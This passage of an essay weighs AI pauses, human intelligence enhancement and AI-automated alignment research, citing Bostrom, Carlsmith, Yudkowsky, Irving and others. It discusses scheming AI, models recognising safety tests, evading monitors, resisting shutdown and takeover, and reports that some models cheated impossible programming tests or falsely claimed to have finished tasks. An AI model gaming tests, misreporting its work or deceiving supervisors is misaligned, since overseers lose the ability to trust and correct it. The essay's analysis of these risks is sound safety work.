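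A decade may also be too short. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a pause and wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

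Enhancement would take even longer, because the children have to grow up first. The two plans can be combined only if the steps stop for decades at some point short of superintelligence. Researchers would then have better models to study than today's, but they would have to choose where to stop without knowing where the danger begins.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how long it is worth delaying superintelligence. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die while waiting. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with an aligned one.

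Safety work in his model reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. If the chance of disaster is p₀ today and safety work lowers it at a rate r, then:

chance of disaster at launch after T years = p₀ × e^(−rT)

The best launch date is the point where another year of safety work would save no more expected life than people would lose by waiting. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without any adjustment for quality of life or for how far off the benefits are:

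| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.8 years |
| 90% | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 2 years |

A shorter wait is better when progress is very slow, because waiting adds little safety, and when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done.

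Bostrom's formula sets no limit on how far research can reduce the risk, whoever does it. A risk of 95 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year would be below 1 per cent after 50 years. Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that there is no limit. Suppose instead that today's researchers could never get the risk below 70 per cent (an s of 0.3), and that each year's work removes 10 per cent of the risk they can still remove. For a starting risk of 95 per cent, the best delay would hardly change, at about 15 years, but the chance of disaster at launch would be 75 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

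With that ceiling, enhancement would have to benefit people alive today a great deal to justify a long wait. More than 70 per cent of them would die within 50 years at the death rate Bostrom assumes. For them, a launch after 50 years would need about a 56 per cent chance of success to match a launch after 15 years with a 25 per cent chance. Anyone who also cares about future generations has much less reason to hurry. Bostrom left future generations out of the calculation, but he doesn't endorse judging only by the interests of living people.

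Bostrom quantifies the feedback-loop objection in a second version of the model. He assumes that safety work cuts the risk by 5 or 10 per cent a year before AGI exists. Once researchers can study a finished system, the rate rises to 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent for the following year. It then falls to 5 or 10 per cent for five years and to 2 per cent after that. On these figures, the first 16 months with the finished system would cut the risk almost in half. The same reduction before AGI exists would take more than 12 years at 5 per cent a year.

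Bostrom's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where AGI would normally take ten years and the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best plan for people alive today would be to build it at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months before using it widely.

He made up these rates for illustration and tells readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. But his recommendation depends heavily on one of them, the burst of progress at the start. That burst can happen only if researchers can study a finished AGI without losing control of it. If the system can already deceive them or escape, the first critical try has begun in the laboratory, and the 16 months may never happen.

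Bostrom also models safety tests, which the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass a test 80 per cent of the time. Repeated tests can identify very dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A system that could recognise the tests would pass more often than its true risk implies.

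### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want time and enhancement together

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a sudden gain in safety from the finished system, and they doubt that today's researchers could succeed at any speed. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they give six years as an example of too little time even for enhanced researchers. Enhancement might make the problem solvable, and a long halt would then give people time to solve it.

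In the model, combining more time with smarter researchers could be worth much more than either alone. Suppose again that today's researchers have an s of 0.3 and a k of 0.03, and that enhancement would double both. If enhanced researchers could start today and had six years, they would have an 18 per cent chance of success. Ordinary researchers with 70 years would have a 26 per cent chance. If ordinary researchers worked for 30 years while the enhanced children grew up, and the enhanced researchers then worked for 40, the chance would be 56 per cent.

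| Plan | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Enhanced researchers, 6 years | 18% |
| Ordinary researchers, 70 years | 26% |
| Ordinary researchers for 30 years, then enhanced ones for 6 | 31% |
| Ordinary researchers for 30 years, then enhanced ones for 40 | 56% |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the assumption that enhancement doubles s. If enhancement doubled only the speed of the work, the full 70-year plan would have a 29 per cent chance of success, barely more than ordinary researchers would have in the same time. If s were already 0.9 for today's researchers, as Muehlhauser's view would suggest, they would have a 79 per cent chance after 70 years, and there would be much less reason to enhance anyone.

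## Is asking smarter humans different from asking AI?

AI might supply better alignment researchers without a thirty-year wait for children to grow up. AI companies already use their models for some alignment research and expect to hand over more of it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe.

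Yet their own plan also hands an unsolved problem to someone more capable than anybody now alive. People who couldn't check an AI's theory of alignment might not be able to check one from a researcher with an IQ of 205 either. Whether the plans really differ depends on where the solver's values come from, whether anyone can check the answers, and how soon the work could start.

### A smaller target than superintelligence

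In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith argued that people should first aim to build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This AI should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research, and it may be easier. If people can build the weaker AI but not an aligned superintelligence, many fast copies of the weaker AI might work out how to build one.

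Critics sometimes describe using AI for alignment research as getting AI to do our alignment homework. Carlsmith replies that nobody complains about AI doing our cancer research homework. Copying homework is a problem because the pupil misses the practice, but with alignment we only need the right answer, provided somebody can tell that it is right.

Carlsmith also asks anyone who thinks that even this AI would fail why enhanced humans would do better. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that enhanced humans would be more able than any living expert. But AI may surpass every living expert too, so ability alone doesn't favor humans.

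### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI could do this work. Yudkowsky expected that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was built. He thought one of them would have to use it in that time to stop everyone else from building one that destroyed the world. He was looking for the least dangerous task that would achieve this, and Ngo suggested having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

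Yudkowsky thought this was much too dangerous. His usual example of a powerful enough task was building microscopic machines that copy themselves and melt the world's graphics chips, though he said he had a different task in mind that would be easier to align. Engineering such machines could already be lethal. But solving alignment would require the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous.

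Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who understands certain subjects can easily find dangerous strategies. A bank takes a bigger risk with the person who redesigns its vault than with the person who mends its roof, because the vault designer has to learn how a thief would get in. Yudkowsky expected the first workable approach to alignment to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about such subjects.

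Ngo replied that AI may be much better at science than at seizing power, since evolution did so little to prepare human brains for science. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. He gave the example of a system that learns to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one.

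Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people lump skills together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky accepted this. Someone who had never heard of eyes or ears might assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

They also disagreed about how closely alignment resembles mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that science is riskier to hand over to an AI than theorem proving because people have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually plan experiments. He thought an AI that only studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall between the two in risk, but he couldn't see how to save the world with it.

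Ngo suggested an AI that could work on experiments for a few hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky said he would use such limits but wouldn't rely on them. He mentioned a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text), which its developers then found could handle about 4,000.

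Later events gave both Ngo and Yudkowsky some support. Companies have trained their models to work on longer and longer tasks because customers pay for that, so they aren't building AIs like Ngo's forgetful scientist. But models now write a lot of AI code and none has used its knowledge to seize control, so thinking about Yudkowsky's forbidden subjects is evidently not fatal at the present level of ability. His warning was about an AI able to *solve* alignment, though, and no model has come close to that.

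Carlsmith agrees that alignment involves more dangerous subjects than most science. But today's models are trained on text from the internet, which includes material on psychology, computer security and alignment itself. Keeping those subjects out would require a very different way of training. He thinks using these models to work on alignment is worth the extra risk, though he accepts that narrower work, such as biology for human enhancement, would be safer.

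### How good do the solver's motives have to be?

Enhanced researchers would start with human motives, whereas an AI gets its motives from training. Carlsmith argues that an AI could have rather strange motives and still be safe enough to help with safety work. It would need to follow instructions and to turn down any chance to deceive its supervisors, escape or resist being switched off. He grants that the world might end up worthless if an AI pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it could, but an AI that helps with safety work doesn't need a goal of that kind.

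These refusals concern actions, not results. An honest bookkeeper won't falsify an entry today, even to prevent five false entries next month. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI that obeys an order to shut down, even though it can't follow further orders afterward. An AI that tried to follow as many orders as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown.

An AI that wants some power also won't necessarily try to take it. It may be reluctant to use the available methods or to risk failing. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. That may be true of a superintelligence, but an AI of intermediate ability on a well-guarded computer would face real obstacles. For some jobs, such as watching another model for suspicious behavior, such an AI might not need any goals that last longer than the job.

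Carlsmith sees several weaknesses in his own argument. Customers will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years. An AI that won't lie but is determined to get a result may find an equally harmful way to get it. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He compares such an AI to image-recognition software, which is reliable enough to be useful even though it misidentifies some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on the strange motives of AIs smarter than humans, and he wants any such period to be short.

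Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave an example of the prediction problem in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model fairly successfully to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. They then trained it on some poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would also write horribly racist poems. A person who objects to racism in conversation usually objects to it in poems too.

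Enhanced researchers would have to meet much the same standard as AI, which is only to be honest and refrain from sabotage. But people have thousands of years of experience of how other people behave when they get promoted, fall out with colleagues or have a chance to steal, whereas they have only a few years of AI tests, some of which the models can recognise.

### What AI has done for alignment so far

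Irving told Reed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have broadly similar plans for superintelligence. The companies train a model to have a good character. They use "scalable oversight", in which models help supervise other models, so that supervision keeps up as AI improves. They also watch the models closely for bad behavior and try to remove whatever they find. Irving thinks this might work, but he says nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects a significant change when models become more capable than their supervisors.

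The plan relies on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. Irving co-wrote it with three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. AI agents and humans study the next model and estimate the chance that it is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the chance looks low enough, the new model joins the workforce and helps to assess its successor. Small risks add up along such a chain. If each assessment had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be only about 60 per cent.

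By 2026, AI was doing some of the work in the early stages of this plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite projects from 2025 and 2026 in which agents created test situations for other models, looked for misbehavior in those models' outputs, and tried to improve scores on measures of alignment. Humans still chose the measures and decided what the results meant.

One of these measures is how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a small-scale version of humans supervising a superintelligence. Suppose a weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and a strong model would get 90 per cent right if it learned from correct answers. Researchers instead train the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and it gets 81 per cent right. It has recovered 21 of the 30 points between 60 and 90, so its score is 70 per cent. An agent can try one training method after another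 and see at once whether the score goes up. But the score doesn't show whether a method that works here would also work on a superintelligence.

The models are also unreliable when they get stuck. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible programming tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Reviewers can catch this fairly easily in programming because they can run the code. Such deception would be far more serious if the impossible task were to make a particular design safe.

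### Which answers can people check?

Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and *fuzzy* if they can't. A mathematical proof is crisp, and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 are an extreme case. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a superintelligence is very fuzzy.

Irving told Reed that the largest uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is whether models will remain much better at tasks with easily verified answers than at tasks that need judgment, intuition and long-term planning. If they do, AI will speed up the easily verified parts of alignment research and leave the rest to humans. Irving thinks people overestimate this gap as an obstacle to AI progress. Even if he is right, a model could become good at tasks that need judgment before anyone could confirm it.

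The gap matters more for alignment than for making AI more powerful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that companies can ultimately judge their progress in AI by their revenue, while alignment researchers have to rely on human judgment, which may be wrong. The commenter thought AI research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people worked on alignment.

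Carlsmith is more hopeful because much of alignment research is ordinary science. For example, researchers can test a lie detector for AI on models they have trained to lie. Even highly theoretical ideas can lead to testable predictions, as Einstein's theory of relativity did. Carlsmith would use AI for a huge amount of this testable work, including work on better ways to evaluate AI, before relying on it for questions that people can settle only by thinking about them. Humans have a much weaker record on such questions, including those in philosophy.

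Human researchers also make mistakes on fuzzy questions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes might be harder for a reviewer to spot than human ones. The table's last column is a judgment about how far each reason would apply to modestly enhanced humans.

| Reason a reviewer may miss the mistake | AI researchers | Enhanced humans |
|---|---|---|
| They learn to produce whatever reviewers approve of | Strongly, because training rewards approval | Somewhat, because careers depend on approval |
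| Their mistakes are unlike human ones | Yes | Probably not often |
| They all tend to make the same mistakes | Very much, if they are copies of one model | Partly |
| They produce too much work to review | Yes | No |
| Their arguments are too hard to follow | Probably, in time | Probably, in time |

An AI might make the second kind of mistake by naming a file "scheming test" where the model being tested can read the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to reveal the test that way, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

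The third reason can make evidence much weaker than it looks. Suppose ten papers each describe a test that a safe AI always passes and a scheming AI passes one time in three. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI has about a one in 59,000 chance of passing all ten. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten papers depend on the same mistaken theory of how the AI thinks, and that a scheming AI would then pass every test. Its overall chance of passing all ten rises to about one in ten, so we could wrongly conclude that it is safe even if every paper reported its results correctly.

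Enhanced humans have no advantage over AIs on the last reason in the table. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people interested in AI risk spent ten years unable to decide whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, although both were honest. Yudkowsky was warning about trusting AIs, which might be lying, but if two honest geniuses with IQs of 205 disagreed, officials would have the same trouble choosing between them.

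### Helping a human to think for longer

In assisted deliberation, an AI lets a human think for longer, or about more things, while the human still makes the judgements. If it worked, it would combine human values with machine speed. Christiano has proposed two well-known versions.

Christiano published the first, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, in April 2012. In it, he tried to give an AI a precisely defined goal without first working out what humans value. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for telling an AI how to find the right goal instead of stating the goal. Christiano's method has four steps.

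1. Record a great deal of data about one person's brain, and define a mathematical model of the person that fits the data.
2. Describe an imaginary world in which this model of the person has an unlimited computer and as much time as they want.
3. Let the person in that world study ethics, create helpers and work out how to judge what the AI does. The process ends by producing a number.
4. Give the real AI the goal of making that number as high as possible.

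The AI only has to reason about what would happen in the imaginary world, not simulate it, much as you can tell that 7 multiplied by itself a million times is odd without calculating it. For instance, Christiano expected an AI to realise early on that the person would object to torture, because people can already work that out.

In the comments on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum post about the proposal, one reader asked how to be sure that a reasonably intelligent person was clever enough for the task, given that a village fool would fail. Another compared the proposal to locking someone in a box for life to answer a moral question, and said that after ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could begin by making the imaginary world extremely pleasant and filling it with company. But he admitted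 that the person would soon realise they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

A third reader thought the job was far too hard for one person, who would have to design a society of copies and protect everyone in it from value drift. Christiano said the proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

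His second version, from 2016, avoids the long imprisonment. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose somebody asks Hugh whether an AI design is safe. He might ask one copy of himself to list the ways the design could fail, and others to examine each one. If every copy asks ten questions and the chain stops six levels below Hugh, about 1.1 million Hughs take part. If each works for one hour, together they do 127 years of round-the-clock thinking, but none of them has time to go mad or drift from Hugh's values.

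No such machine exists, but Christiano proposed to approach it in stages:

1. Train a model to answer simple questions as Hugh would.
2. Give Hugh many copies of the model as assistants, so that he can answer harder questions by dividing them up.
3. Train a new model to give directly the answers that Hugh and his assistants reached together.
4. Give Hugh copies of the new model and repeat.

### Does the helper need to be dangerous already?

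One objection comes from the plan-space argument. An assistant that helps someone think usefully about curing cancer has to pick out the few lines of thought worth following from a vast number that lead nowhere, which is already a search through plan space. An assistant that does this well has the ability people were worried about, so whoever built it must have already solved the hard part of alignment.

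Christiano answers that each assistant only has to do what Hugh would do with a little time and some help, so no single assistant has to find a brilliant plan. Machine learning is good at copying such behavior. The system's power comes from combining a very large number of ordinary human steps, and Hugh's judgment guides the search throughout because every step imitates him.

Yudkowsky agrees that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as the person. He doubts that training can produce one, rather than a model that usually gives that person's answers but has peculiarities of its own. He also doubts that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. A thousand clerks with pencils could carry out every step of a dangerous computer program without knowing what it was for. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he adds that he couldn't find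 any one concrete version of the scheme in which all of Christiano's replies to separate objections held at once.

The scheme also requires that people can divide hard thinking into short pieces. In a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, which Carlsmith mentions, dividing up programming tasks was less efficient than letting one person do the whole thing. If alignment needs a long series of insights, as Yudkowsky believes, a million Hughs with an hour each might not have even the first one. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the pieces will still be fuzzy, and that existing methods can't properly combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

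Another approach to scalable oversight sets equally capable AIs against each other. Irving compares this to Lyndon Johnson, who decided when the US Senate voted while he was majority leader. According to Irving, Johnson would watch senators come and go and call the vote when enough of his opponents had left. Nobody else was paying such close attention. Irving thinks a second Johnson on the other side would have told everyone about the trick, and they could have changed the rule. An AI might likewise expose a flaw in another AI's argument that no human would have found. But the human still has to recognise the flaw once it is pointed out, and the two AIs must not share the same blind spot.

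### How soon could each begin?

AI can start now, but enhanced children born today wouldn't begin work until the late 2040s. AI can also work faster than people, and companies can run as many copies as they have chips for. Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, or could take 10 to 20. On either estimate, AI would have to do the alignment research unless a halt to AI development gave the children time to grow up.

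AI's speed is less of an advantage for alignment than it seems, because without some restraint the same models will also speed up the research that makes AI more powerful. Alignment is also a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train a model on and few experts to judge its output. Carlsmith therefore thinks slowing AI development is extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research. Irving wants governments to begin slowing it now.

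### The differences that remain

When an experiment or a proof checker can settle a question, it hardly matters whether a human or an AI found the answer. AI has a clear advantage on such questions because it is cheaper, faster and already available. A halt that left existing models in use would preserve much of that advantage, and enhanced researchers could later use the same models.

Outsiders might be unable to check answers to open-ended questions, whether the answers come from smarter humans or from AI. They would have to trust the solver to be honest and to admit when it didn't know. Modestly enhanced humans have an advantage because people have much more experience of how humans behave in new situations than of how AIs do. That advantage shrinks as enhancement becomes more extreme, and it would also shrink if researchers learned to predict how an AI's training affects its behavior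 in new situations. Assisted deliberation has the same advantage only to the extent that the copies are accurate.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks that if the world could hold back AI for as long as it liked, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the workers people trust most. Those workers would probably be human for a long time, and might be enhanced. He puts more effort into the AI plan mainly because he doubts the world will hold back for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI can't do the job safely, so they would rather try to get a long halt, however difficult that is.

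## Could the dangerous step be avoided altogether?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a long halt so that enhanced researchers can build an aligned superintelligence at the end of it. Somebody would still have to make the first critical try, though probably with better odds than today's researchers would have. But enhanced humans might find that they can make everything people used to want from a superintelligence without needing to build one.

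In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it. People solve it if they build superintelligent agents, prevent a takeover and get substantial benefits from those agents. They avoid it if no AI takes over and they never build such agents. By this definition, humanity is avoiding the problem now. Carlsmith points out that avoidance has to last forever, because otherwise somebody will eventually build the agents and people will either cope with them or fail.

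### People instead of superintelligence

The usual public argument for building very capable AI is that human ingenuity has brought us medicine, energy and entertainment, and a smarter AI would bring more. Benson-Tilsen replies that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, nobody would need to gamble on AI to do it. People who wanted AI for other reasons would also lose their best justification.

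This is the substitution argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnology researchers and funders. They argue that enhancement could help this way even if alignment turns out to be too hard for the enhanced researchers. Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research, isn't sure whether enhanced children would help more by solving alignment or by finding some other way to make the world safe.

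Better medicine would reduce how much risk is acceptable in Bostrom's timing model. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die if no one ever built a superintelligence. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live without one and 1,400 with an aligned one. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/1,400). If enhanced researchers found treatments that gave people 700 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 50 per cent. It would fall to 10 per cent only if the treatments gave people 1,260 years.

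That compares launching now with never launching, but people who live longer also risk less by waiting. Bostrom imagines everyone becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. Yet he thinks a launch could eventually be worthwhile even if nobody died any more, as long as a superintelligence would make life much better, people preferred that sooner, and safety research kept making progress. So in his model, better medicine is a strong reason to postpone superintelligence but a weaker reason to give it up.

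### Horses and cars

In an online exchange with Benson-Tilsen, a critic thought that people build AI because they believe they can, and because they expect it to cost less, need less sleep and arrive much sooner than the smartest possible humans. The critic doubted that worry about a shortage of geniuses motivates them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that accelerates research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If enhanced people tripled the usual pace, the same progress would take 33 years, after the roughly 20 years they would need to grow up.

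Benson-Tilsen accepted that a single company can always say that somebody else will build the AI if it doesn't. He meant the substitution argument for people who are asked to support a worldwide ban and worry about giving up a cure for cancer, and it is much more convincing for them. It gives a company little reason to drop out of a race, but it could make voters more willing to accept and keep a ban.

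A reader of Muehlhauser's 2013 post argued that if enhancement turned out to be easier than AI, people would keep improving faster than any AI they could build. The ability an AI needed to be smarter than humans would keep rising, and investors would have little reason to fund AI. Another reader replied that an AI needs only some fixed level of ability to start improving itself, and that this level doesn't rise when people get smarter. Enhancement has also been the slower technology so far. AI systems already help mathematicians with research, while embryo selection still offers only a few IQ points.

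Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can't keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T appeared. A horse with enough machinery in it could in principle keep pace with a racing car, but nobody could have built one before or around the time of the first racing cars, even with a twenty-year head start.

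They apply the same reasoning to devices that connect a brain to a computer. Screens already deliver information to the brain very efficiently, and a device that delivered skills or experience would have to fit them into what a person already knows and believes. Scientists are nowhere near understanding how the brain stores such things. If they worked it out, a person might learn to control ten computers at once, but an AI could use the same method to control a million.

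The comparison is a good reason to think that enhancement can't replace a halt. It is a weaker objection to using enhanced people in place of AI during a halt, because they wouldn't have to outperform AI. They would only need to provide enough of what the public wants from AI to keep the halt popular.

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. MIRI says in *The problem* that nobody should build it "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can do so without destroying themselves, which leaves open whether anyone should build it afterwards.

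### The arithmetic of a lasting ban

Suppose a ban on superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and that if it fails, somebody builds an unaligned one. The chance that the ban lasts a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the ban has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes failure almost certain given enough time.

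This is what the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls a state risk, which, like the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain in a situation. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as by launching a superintelligence. Suppose enhanced researchers had the 40 per cent chance of surviving the first critical try that we imagined at the start. A ban with a yearly risk of 1 per cent would give people a better chance of surviving the next 91 years than an immediate launch would. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the ban would be better for about 900 years. People could also keep the ban until research had improved the odds, and then launch.

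A ban can have a real chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risk keeps falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out the condition for dangerous technologies in general. If R is the sum of the risk in every future year, then:

chance of surviving for ever = e^(−R)

If the yearly risk never approaches zero, or approaches it too slowly, R is infinite and the chance is zero. The table applies their formula to a ban, using invented yearly risks.

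| Yearly risk of failure | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | almost never | never |
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | never |
| Starts at 1%, falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 50% | 9% | never |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 100 years | 49% | 24% | 24% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 20 years | 76% | 75% | 75% |

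The third and fourth bans are almost equally likely to survive the first century, so people living through it could hardly tell them apart. Yet one is sure to fail eventually, while the other has about a one in four chance of lasting for ever. Even a ban with a low yearly risk of failure can become unlikely to last if that risk rises. If it began at 0.1 per cent and doubled every 50 years, the ban would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting 100 years but only a 1 per cent chance of lasting 300.

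### What would make the risk fall or rise

Cheaper computing would raise the risk. If chips kept improving at the pace that worried Belrose, the same money would buy about a million times more computing power after 50 years. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $1,000, and inspectors would have to watch a large part of the population. Bostrom mentions this possibility among the ways a pause could go wrong. A lasting ban would probably have to limit chips as well as AI, and it would still have to deal with theorists who need only a notebook and a laptop.

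He also lists dangers of enforcing the ban. Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move AI research into secret military programmes. Or they might build a surveillance system strong enough to enforce the ban but also to keep a dictator in power. Such surveillance could bring the yearly risk from AI close to zero and still leave people with a terrible future.

Enhancement could lower the risk. Benson-Tilsen expects a richer society to have more money and attention to spare for monitoring research and negotiating treaties. If enhancement is widely available, it should also help the majority who oppose building dangerous AI restrain the minority who want to build it. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to persuade almost everyone to leave AI alone for 100 years, but he thinks part of the problem is a lack of ideas, which smarter people could supply.

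Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more formal reason to expect wealth to help. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. In their main example:

yearly risk = d × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety, and d is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people give up half of what they could consume, they are as well off as before, but the risk falls to 2 × ¼, or half, of what it was. This works only if β is larger than α, meaning that sacrifices reduce the risk more strongly than new technology increases it.

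According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument because it blamed the risk on consumption, when technology is the more likely cause. The 2024 version makes technology dangerous, which answers much of that objection. But nobody has measured α or β for a ban on AI. Getting richer won't help if each improvement in chips helps secret projects more than any affordable inspection can hinder them.

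Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider what happens if safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology speeds up. The total risk can then go from finite to infinite, so a civilization that might have lasted forever is certain to fail. Enhancement could have this effect if, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests, it speeds up researchers more than regulators. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasize in a 2025 version of the paper that standing still isn't safe either, because some dangerous technologies already exist. This favors banning only superintelligence, so that medicine and other research can continue, over stopping progress in general.

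### How much could people do without it?

Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly get the main benefits of superintelligence without building the agents he fears. They might use systems that don't pursue goals, systems good at only one subject, or many AI agents only somewhat smarter than humans. Enhanced humans and brain emulations could also do some of the work. He would accept slower progress, and even a major loss of benefits, if it made an AI takeover sufficiently less likely.

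How much we would lose by relying on enhanced scientists instead of a superintelligence would depend on what slows each task down. Suppose a new drug takes three years of thought and nine years of trials and manufacturing. Enhanced scientists who thought three times as fast would finish in ten years, and a superintelligence that thought instantly would still need nine. It might find ways to shorten the trials, but a trial of a treatment for ageing has to last long enough to show whether patients are ageing more slowly. Enhanced scientists could use narrow AI tools to predict how a molecule will behave and interpret surprising results themselves, so no AI would have to plan the whole project.

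The gap would be much wider in work that is almost entirely thinking, such as mathematics and software. A ban that left existing models in use would preserve many of the benefits in those fields.

The protection an aligned superintelligence could offer is harder to replace. Bostrom expects it to help people prevent wars and defend themselves against new biological weapons. One forum commenter denied that the only alternative to superintelligence is stagnation, arguing that each gain in human wisdom makes the next reckless gamble less likely. But the commenter also feared that only something far more capable than people could stop destructive technologies from spreading. If a ban on superintelligence failed, even very clever humans would be a poor defence against one that somebody else built.

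Another commenter proposed that humanity keep making itself more capable, perhaps forever, while remaining free to reconsider. Taken far enough, this would again raise the doubt about whether extremely enhanced people would keep human values.

### A civilization that searches hard

A world of geniuses would still search hard for whatever its companies and governments rewarded. According to the plan-space argument, plans that work can do harm no matter who finds them. In the 1920s, chemists looking for a cheap way to stop car engines from knocking discovered that adding lead to petrol worked very well. Cars then spread lead through the air for decades, damaging children's brains.

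Benson-Tilsen thinks giving people more power is good, though he mentions leaded petrol as an exception. He thinks the long trend towards longer lives, more leisure and less war suggests that prosperity usually leads societies to aim at better things. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the opposing argument that society mostly rewards quick, local gains, so too little of the new talent would go into work that benefits everyone in the distant future. Smarter chemists would find the next profitable additive sooner, and smarter toxicologists could also discover its harm sooner if someone funded the research.

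This danger is usually less severe than the danger from an unaligned superintelligence, because people have time to notice the damage and the power to stop it. Employees can refuse to take part or tell a newspaper, and governments eventually banned leaded petrol. With an engineered disease, they might not have that time. A civilization that avoided superintelligence but had millions more gifted biologists would have to include such diseases in its total risk.

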